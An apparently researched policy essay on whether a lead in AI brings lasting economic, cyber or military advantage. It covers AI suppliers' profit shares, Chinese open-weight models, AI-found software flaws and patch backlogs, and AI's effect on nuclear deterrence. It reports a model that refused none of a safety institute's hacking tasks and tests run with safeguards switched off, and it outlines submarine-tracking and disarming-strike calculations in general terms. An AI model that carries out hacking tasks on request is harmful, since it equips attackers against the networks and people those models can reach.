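Most of the value of an innovation usually goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, but rivals' imitations and improvements reduced their extra profits by about 20% a year.

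If AI followed this pattern and American AI created $1 trillion of value a year for users in other countries, its suppliers would make about $22 billion in extra profit. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would collect at most $4.6 billion of that. The United States would also gain from the wages and ordinary profits of the export business, but foreigners would get most of the benefit. A country that bought all its AI abroad could therefore still do very well from using it.

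Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century, and a supplier with little competition can keep more. Nvidia is better placed to do so than companies whose customers can choose among many similar models. An AI developer might also keep an unusually large share if its model replaced whole teams of workers and no rival could match it. But if several companies offered equally good models, competition would force them to pass most of the savings on to customers, as it did with earlier technologies.

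China might profit even less from a large market share. CSIS observes that Chinese industrial policy often supports entire sectors, which encourages many companies to compete and reduces their earnings. Total profits in China's electric-vehicle industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, although the industry became one of the country's best-known successes. Chinese AI developers are now trying to earn more abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

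Governments may care more about influence than about profit. A supplier can affect which technical standards other countries use and, through training, how a model answers political questions. It may also be able to cut its customers off, but that power depends heavily on what it supplies. A cloud company can close an account immediately. A chipmaker can refuse to deliver new chips, but those already installed will keep working for years. The developer of an open-weight model can withhold later versions but can't switch off copies already downloaded.

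The United States is therefore strongest in the layers that give suppliers the most power over their customers, while China has its largest share where suppliers have the least. American companies' closed models fall in between, because a developer can cut off a customer at once, but the customer may be able to switch to a rival's model. Chow reports that officials in Washington are still debating how tightly to control access to the best American models. If they often restrict access, foreign businesses will have more reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

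### Whether AI is like Huawei's 5G

The committee chairmen compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

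Chinese AI has spread for similar reasons. It is affordable and has state support, and each buyer has little reason to consider the risk to the whole country. The chairmen argue that AI could be the harder problem, because a company can modify a model, rename it and put it inside another product. Finding every copy would be harder than finding the radios on phone masts, as the secrecy about Composer 2 illustrates.

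The comparison is weaker when it comes to replacing the technology. To replace its equipment, a phone company has to buy new hardware, send engineers to masts and make sure everything works with the rest of the network. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. Businesses can also run the models on their own servers. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk that user data will go directly to China. A hidden flaw in a model could still do harm, but the model's developer wouldn't have the continuing access that a supplier who maintains a network may have.

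Huawei was also paid for its equipment, while many users of Chinese models pay the developers nothing. A national data centre full of one supplier's chips is closer to a 5G network, since it is expensive to build and slow to replace. In that business, the United States is the main exporter, and countries such as Qatar have to decide how much to depend on it.

Huawei did not win the whole world market either. The research firm Dell'Oro Group put Huawei's share of telecoms equipment revenue at about 31% in 2024. Britain and several other countries ordered their phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks, which helped its European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Many poorer countries kept buying from Huawei. Cheap, capable equipment gave China a large share, but governments that feared dependence kept the market divided.

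Restrictions on Chinese AI could divide the market in the same way. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) quotes experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that it would raise American companies' costs. The cost warning is plausible whatever the state newspaper's motives, because the companies chose these models partly to save money.

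### What could still tip the market for models

Whether one country can take most of the market for models depends largely on how many tasks need the best model. Cheap models are often good enough for routine work, as Kahl argued, but for designing a drug or running a large software project, a small improvement in reliability may be worth far more than the difference in price. As models improve, cheap ones will be able to do today's difficult tasks, but customers will also find harder tasks for the best ones.

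A large American lead would move more of the valuable work to American models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that the market could change quickly if one company made a breakthrough that put it far ahead. In their earlier paper, they expected that if models could improve themselves, progress would be so fast that only companies investing even more in research, production and marketing would keep a lasting advantage.

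Even then, the leader would need enough compute to serve the world. Suppose its model were ten times as useful as any other, but it could supply only a fifth of the demand. It would sell to the customers willing to pay most, and everyone else would use something worse. The leader could collect most of the industry's profits while its rivals handled most of the tasks. This would be a more extreme version of the division already visible on OpenRouter.

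## How long an AI advantage in cyber operations lasts

Military advantages are harder to measure than market shares because governments keep their best weapons secret. Cyber operations, which include breaking into a rival's computers and keeping the rival out of one's own, are a partial exception. Companies sell the AI models that are best at hacking, outside testers compare those models, and some software makers publish how many flaws they fix. This public evidence makes cyber operations the clearest current test of what a few months' lead in AI is worth militarily.

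### Why finding flaws first helps both attack and defence

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash a computer, read its data or take control of it. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the software's maintainers, who then write a fix, called a patch. The finder can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to break in. Finding flaws helps with both attack and defence, so the country with the best AI for finding them has an advantage in both.

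The country that leads in AI can't make full use of its lead for both defense and spying, because the United States and China run much of the same software. Linux, for example, runs most of the world's servers. If American researchers report a flaw in Linux, the patch also stops American spies from using the flaw against Chinese servers. If the spies keep the flaw secret, American servers remain open to anyone else who finds it.

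An attacker's advantage shrinks as maintainers patch flaws and as rivals' AI becomes able to find the same flaws. Even after a rival's AI catches up, the rival still has to search its software, write patches and install them, so the attacker's advantage can outlast the lead in AI by months.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that less careful developers would soon have the same ability. The company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first. In June it announced that about 150 more would join (Anthropic,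 *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's product and supported its case for a "decisive lead" over China, but other organisations could check many of the results.

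The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated serious. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

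More than 100 people contributed code to this work, which few software projects could match. Mozilla also says that a single serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of protection. Its engineers had earlier changed the browser's design to close off one route between layers, and they watched the AI try that route many times and fail. A design change like this can keep working even when attackers' AI gets better at finding individual mistakes.

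### How long China took to catch up

Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". JPMorganChase reported that some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", because this time an American model had surprised the Chinese. In June the Chinese security company 360 announced "China's version of Mythos" and said China "cannot afford to wait" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*).

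JPMorganChase expected China to develop comparable technology but didn't say when. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, which implied that one would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

Some researchers thought it had happened sooner. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report from June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched Mythos at finding some kinds of bugs. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and in July Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at carrying out complete attacks.

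Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated company networks. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as April's Mythos Preview, a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview in about six months and anyone could download a model that good after about seven, so the July estimate was roughly right.

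By then, however, American companies had built more capable models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

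Thesis9 points out that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards matters little when comparing states, since a government that controls a model could do the same. The missing security team matters more, because important military networks have people watching them.

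China had therefore matched one American model, but the best American models were still ahead. For defenders, the six or seven months mattered most, because that was how long they had to fix the flaws Mythos Preview could find before others could find them too. An attacker facing a well-defended network may care more about having the best model available, which the United States still had in December.

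When a Chinese company matches an American model and publishes the weights, criminals and smaller states gain its hacking ability as well. Moonshot can't recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that didn't refuse any of the institute's hacking tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

### How far fixing lags behind finding

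Defenders used only part of the time they had. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the public list of flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software. As of 2 November, the list showed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain VulnCheck's harsh tone.

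| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count | Marked fixed on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| Early September | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the September figures from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic counted 208 more patches between September and November, so progress was faster than VulnCheck's complaint of only 15 more fixes suggests. But even on Anthropic's figures, the number of reported flaws awaiting a patch tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

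These counts exclude flaws that companies fix in their own products. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid security teams are probably fixing flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects.

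People have to check what the AI finds, and this takes time. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work to people who may have less time for it. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

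AI could write the patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. Few of the patches both closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's behavior unchanged. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying mistake. The models would probably do better on simpler flaws, and both are now several months old.

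A patch also protects only the people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of fixed flaws private for several months so that attackers can't use them against people who haven't updated. Moody's found that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

Most unpatched flaws never lead to an attack. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 software flaws published in 2026 by 9 November. Anthropic was credited with finding 442 of these, and VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of those 442. This is more reassuring about ordinary crime than about governments, because a spy agency that used a flaw carefully would try to keep anyone from noticing.

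### What a six-month lead leaves open

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of fixing matters. If the leading country fixes a constant fraction *f* of its remaining flaws each month, then after *m* months

share still open = (1 − f)^m

If 10% of the remaining flaws are closed each month, 53% are still open when a six-month lead ends. Halving the number of flaws doesn't halve the danger, though, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose an attack requires three particular flaws, one for each layer of protection, and the attacker can find 20 separate sets of three. The last column shows the chance that at least one set still has all three flaws open.

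| Length of lead | Still open at 4% fixed a month | Still open at 10% fixed a month | Chance that an attack works, at 10% fixed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 53% | 96% |
| 12 months | 61% | 28% | 37% |
| 24 months | 38% | 8% | 1% |

In this example, six months of fixing barely helps, but two years almost eliminates the danger. This supports Anthropic's preference for a lead of 12–24 months, but only if defenders work quickly. If they fixed 4% a month, the attacker would still have about a 66% chance after two years. Anthropic's figures imply that open-source maintainers were clearing very roughly 3–5% of the reported backlog each month.

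Real defenders can do better than the example suggests by fixing the most dangerous flaws first or by redesigning software, as Mozilla did, but they can also do worse because programmers keep adding code with new mistakes. Either way, a country that used its lead only to collect secret flaws for attacks would leave nearly all the flaws in its own software unfixed, and would be as exposed as before when its rival caught up.

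### Attackers who don't need the best model

The attacks that became more common in late 2026 didn't depend on a lead in AI. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI made it possible to exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Horne also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

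Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

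A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for attacking an organisation that neglects basic security. A country's lead in frontier models therefore gives it little protection from ordinary attacks, and the American lead didn't prevent the ones the NCSC described. The best model helps an attacker most against targets that have already fixed the obvious problems, which probably include the military networks a rival would most want to enter.

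### Whether a short lead can bring lasting access

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, so a state could use a six-month lead to enter many networks and stay there after its rival caught up. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC found some of the autumn attacks gave hackers a foothold for later use. If an attack takes hours and costs tens of dollars, six months is long enough to try thousands of targets.

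Hackers have also kept access to networks for years without today's AI. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had been inside some organisations' networks for at least five years. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says suspected Chinese government hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that would profit from the faster American cyber build-up it recommends, and it presents neither the hackers' link to the Chinese government nor their use of AI as confirmed.

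But an intruder has to avoid discovery for as long as the access is meant to last. Once the rival has equally good AI, it can search its own networks for signs of a break-in as well as for flaws. It can also replace equipment, change passwords or disconnect important systems, and it has more reason to do so if it knows its opponent had a lead. Intruders can stay hidden for years, as Volt Typhoon did, but defenders can eventually find them.

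The value of a short lead in cyber operations also depends on what the access is for. A spy who copies secret documents keeps them even if the victim discovers the break-in the next day, so a short lead can bring lasting gains in intelligence. Wartime sabotage is harder to prepare, because the access has to last until the war starts, the target systems may have changed by then, and the attacker can't fully test the attack without revealing it.

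So a state with a six-month lead could probably gain lasting access to some of its rival's networks, especially neglected civilian ones. There is much less reason to think it could keep control of all the networks its rival would need to fight back, and the rival might have footholds in the leading state's networks too.

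## Whether AI could overturn the military and nuclear balance

To dominate another great power, a country would need AI that gave it a large advantage in conventional war, because breaking into a rival's networks doesn't defeat its armed forces. It would also have to stop the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. New technology has often brought conventional advantages, usually after a long delay, but no country has ever disarmed a nuclear power.

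### Who gains from a new military technology

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was slow to see what it was for. Its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could attack on its own as a mobile airfield.

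The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* to explain his adoption-capacity theory. In this theory, two things determine how fast a military innovation spreads and who benefits. The first is money, including whether civilian customers help pay for the technology. The second is how much an armed force has to reorganise, especially if the change threatens its idea of its main task or the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots.

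| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads quickly, so the first user's advantage is short | Helps whoever is willing to change, including weaker countries |
| High cost | Helps rich countries | Few can follow, so the first successful users stay ahead for a long time |

The Soviet Union tried for decades to master aircraft carrier warfare and failed. By contrast, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia was the first to combine them to move large armies quickly, but it kept that advantage only until other armies reorganised too.

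Horowitz wrote in 2018 about AI built for single tasks, and he left open whether it would spread quickly or favour rich countries. Software can spread quickly because it is easy to copy, but expensive compute, or research that only armed forces do, would favour rich countries. Both patterns now seem to apply, since Chinese developers match American models within months but few countries have the chips to run them on a large scale.

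In *Engines of power*, Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe apply Ding's economic theory to armies and expect a slower change. Their main case is electricity, which affected communications, transport, fortifications and the aiming of guns, and made the factories that supplied armies more productive. These changes took decades. The dynamo dates from 1866, but Russia still hadn't electrified its army by the First World War.

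Russia failed even though its armed forces paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised companies. They had no strong civilian electrical industry to draw on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men. Yet Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, which needed a much smaller group of specialists. If poverty or conservative generals had been the main problem, Russia should have fallen equally far behind in both fields.

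If AI followed electricity's timetable, the largest military effects of the breakthroughs of the early 2010s might not arrive until the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe also doubt Horowitz's scenario, in which AI spreads rapidly and narrows the gaps between armies. They expect AI to favour armies that can recruit from a large civilian pool of AI engineers. But they rely on one historical case, and AI, unlike electricity, could do some of the engineers' work. If it can write and adapt its own software, it could remove much of the delay caused by a shortage of engineers. It would do less to shorten the time needed to build weapons and retrain troops.

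### Drones, targeting and command

Recent wars show that cheap technology can change the fighting much sooner than the 2050s. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. He considers such gains important but nothing new in military history. These cases are weak evidence about frontier AI, because people steered most of the drones.

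AI could make a larger difference to targeting. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses algorithms to search drone video for objects of interest, which would otherwise take many analysts. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce this danger by moving its missile launchers around and hiding them, if it had time to prepare.

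Once both sides have such AI, Fearon expects it to help defenders more, because attackers are exposed as they cross open ground. Similarly, Horowitz points out that machine guns helped attackers when their opponents had none, but contributed to the stalemate in the trenches when both sides had them.

In command systems, AI can combine reports from thousands of sensors and recommend what to do. This would speed up decisions, but commanders couldn't be sure that an enemy hadn't tampered with the system. Fearon suggests that if both sides had this doubt, they might be slightly less willing to start a war. If one side alone could clear its networks of intruders and shut down the other side's networks, it could gain a great deal in the short run. He doesn't know whether that is realistic.

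Armed forces can buy AI systems without learning to use them well. Ding and Dafoe write that China's military tends to look for "trump card" weapons against particular American strengths and has weak links to the civilian information-technology sector. Kahl and Mitre, by contrast, stress Beijing's power to make companies share technology. If Ding and Dafoe are right, Chinese military purchases of AI could grow a lot before they changed how most of the army fights.

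The Pentagon has the opposite problem. It has strong companies to buy from, but its procurement is slow. It plans to bring its drone efforts together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. By Horowitz's theory, the command will matter most if drone specialists can reach the top ranks without first commanding ships or flying fighters.

### Better software against more weapons

Lanchester's equations of combat offer a rough way to compare quality with quantity. If every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, then

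fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

The size of each force is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. A country with 1,000 drones would therefore need each one to be nine times as effective as an enemy drone to match a force of 3,000. If the drones could only fight one against one, three times as effective would be enough.

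A ninefold improvement may be hard to get from better software. If a drone already hits its target half the time, perfect aim only doubles its effectiveness, enough to offset an enemy force about 40% larger. AI could add more by coordinating swarms or letting drones keep flying when an enemy jams their radio signals. Because updating software is much quicker than building factories, a lead in AI would help most at the start of a war, and production would matter more as both sides replaced their losses.

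Fearon suggests that AI's most important military use may be to make weapons factories far more efficient. If so, Americans have reason to worry about China's strength in manufacturing. But even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people must still make thousands of decisions about parts, suppliers, budgets and training, and they often want different things. Fearon thinks solving these problems depends more on how well a government and society work than on the quality of their AI.

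### Why nuclear weapons limit what an army can win

North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of the combined economies of the United States and South Korea, yet they can't safely invade it. Fearon uses North Korea to explain what nuclear weapons changed. Before 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities even while its own army is losing. It needs only a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate.

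Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. AI that gave a country a huge economy or unbeatable drones therefore wouldn't let it safely conquer a nuclear rival.

Winning the race to AGI might let a country prevail almost everywhere outside a nuclear-armed rival's own territory. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that nuclear threats are credible only when a country's vital interests are at stake. The United States didn't threaten nuclear war to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and it probably couldn't credibly do so over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A nuclear-armed country that lost the race could therefore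 still protect its own territory but might lose one proxy war after another.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance" and distinguishes it from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state can also defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. To gain a monopoly, a state would have to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, intercept them in flight or prevent anyone from ordering their launch.

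### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for their wakes on the surface.

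*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country might build such a system. A large fleet of radar satellites would watch for submarines' wakes in any weather. Other satellites would use lasers that can detect even stationary submarines, down to about 200 metres, when the sky is clear. Neither type of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to.

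The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could keep their submarines in waters close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon relays a more unusual suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies.

Navies have sometimes fallen behind in this contest. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. They were noisier than American submarines, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the US Navy couldn't have destroyed them all at once. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy said, so missing one could be catastrophic.

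AI is better suited to finding Russian and Chinese missile launchers mounted on lorries. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, which gives an AI examples to learn from. If AI narrows the search enough, an attacker can use nuclear weapons to destroy everything in the remaining area without knowing a launcher's exact position.

But the lorries' crews can hide cheaply by driving faster, building decoys, covering stretches of road with netting and moving under cloud. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI will also make deception more effective, acting as a "fog of war machine". For example, a defender can use AI to help design better decoys if an attacker's AI can recognise the old ones.

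### Missile defence

A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to arrive and travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound. The defence has to detect it, predict its path and hit it, possibly while hundreds of others are on their way. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

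Pimpale argues that missile defence has failed mainly because of its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defence can stop. AI might reverse this by doing most of the engineering, cutting the price of an interceptor to, say, $100,000. The country with the better AI could then build interceptors faster than its rival could afford to build missiles.

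Decoys could undo much of this advantage. If each missile releases nine decoys that the defence can't tell from the real warhead, the defence needs at least ten interceptors for each missile. Ten interceptors at $100,000 each cost $1 million, the same as the missile. AI would therefore have to improve decoy recognition as well as make interceptors cheaper.

The cost savings are uncertain too. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies and found that manufacturing and launch operations made up 31–51% of spending. The rest went to research, administration and sales. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level, not to a tenth. But Pimpale argues that the price of purchased parts also includes a lot of engineering. For example, a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000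 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. To make rockets ten times cheaper, AI would have to cut suppliers' costs as well.

Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop weapons that arrive another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans. Fearon adds that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already hidden drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields.

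### Disrupting command

An attacker could try to block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. America's nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks.

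A cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered. Testing the attack on the real network might also start the war if the other side noticed. Countries can make their networks harder to enter by physically disconnecting them from other computers and by using printed codes.

Some countries have also planned for retaliation after their leaders are dead. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to start retaliation if it judged that an attack had killed the leadership. Disrupting command therefore might not prevent retaliation, and could trigger it.

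### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker's chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of targets rises. If it has a probability *p* of destroying each warhead, and each outcome is independent of the others, then its chance of destroying all *n* warheads is

chance of complete success = p^n

The table gives the results for a rival with 200 warheads. The last column adds a missile defence that stops 90% of the surviving warheads.

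| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |

An attacker that destroyed 95% of the warheads would still almost certainly face retaliation, because about ten would survive. At 99.9%, it would probably succeed, but would still have about an 18% chance of losing at least one city. Judging each technology separately is risky because, as the last column shows, a strike and a missile defence that would each fail alone could work fairly well together.

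Real outcomes aren't independent. Suppose the 200 warheads are on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine. Its chance of destroying them all is about 60%, far above 0.004%. The average number of surviving warheads is still ten, but they now survive in groups of 20. If the attacker relied on a single method that found either every submarine or none, it would have a 95% chance of complete success, and in the other 5% of cases all 200 warheads would survive.

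Relying on one method also makes an attacker's estimates less trustworthy. An AI might calculate from its sensor data that it has a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead. But if there is a 10% chance that the rival has fooled the sensors, which would make the whole attack fail, the overall chance of success drops from 82% to 74%. The attacker can't rehearse the strike to check whether the sensors have been fooled.

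A defender can protect itself against a single breakthrough by relying on several kinds of weapon. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a method of finding submarines could expose its whole arsenal. Against a country that also has mobile launchers and bombers, an attacker would need three different methods. If each had an 80% chance of working, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all three working would be only 51%.

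How much certainty a government would want before attacking is a political question. Many academics think an attack that left even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons intact would be suicidal. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could give a country more bargaining power even if it remained unlikely to destroy all of its rival's weapons, provided the rival believed that the country might risk a nuclear war.

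### Whether superintelligence could find another way

Fearon concludes that AI is very unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly the first time, while the defender needs only one type of countermeasure to succeed. He also argues that an AI's intelligence can't make up for missing information. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no computer can know the result before the order goes out. A defender can decide where to move its launchers in the same way.

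Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that this list of methods may be too short. They warn of "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet foresee, and describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Showing that every known method of disarming a rival would fail doesn't rule out an unknown method that would work. People in 1900 couldn't have foreseen the atomic bombs of 1945, because physicists hadn't yet discovered nuclear fission.

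Fearon answers that planning becomes impossible if a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow. Such a machine might control people's minds, and nobody could trust even their own government with it, so racing to build it would make little sense. This is a good objection to treating imagined powers as facts. But it doesn't show that a new method is impossible, and a government may reasonably worry about a 5% chance of one.

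The outcome may depend more on speed than on the limits of intelligence. A defender has to notice a new threat, choose a countermeasure and build it before the attacker is ready. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, the navy might not be able to fix it quickly.

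Attackers also have to build new hardware, and a rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors being deployed and have years to respond. Winter-Levy is more concerned about improvements nobody can see. If an AI suddenly became much better at interpreting the images and signals a country already collects, a rival might not know its mobile launchers were exposed. A short lead in AI therefore threatens mobile launchers more than submarines, because finding submarines would probably take a lot of new equipment.

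Defenders could also overreact. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to let more people order a nuclear launch, or to build systems that launch automatically. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. AI might therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't enable any state to win one.

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

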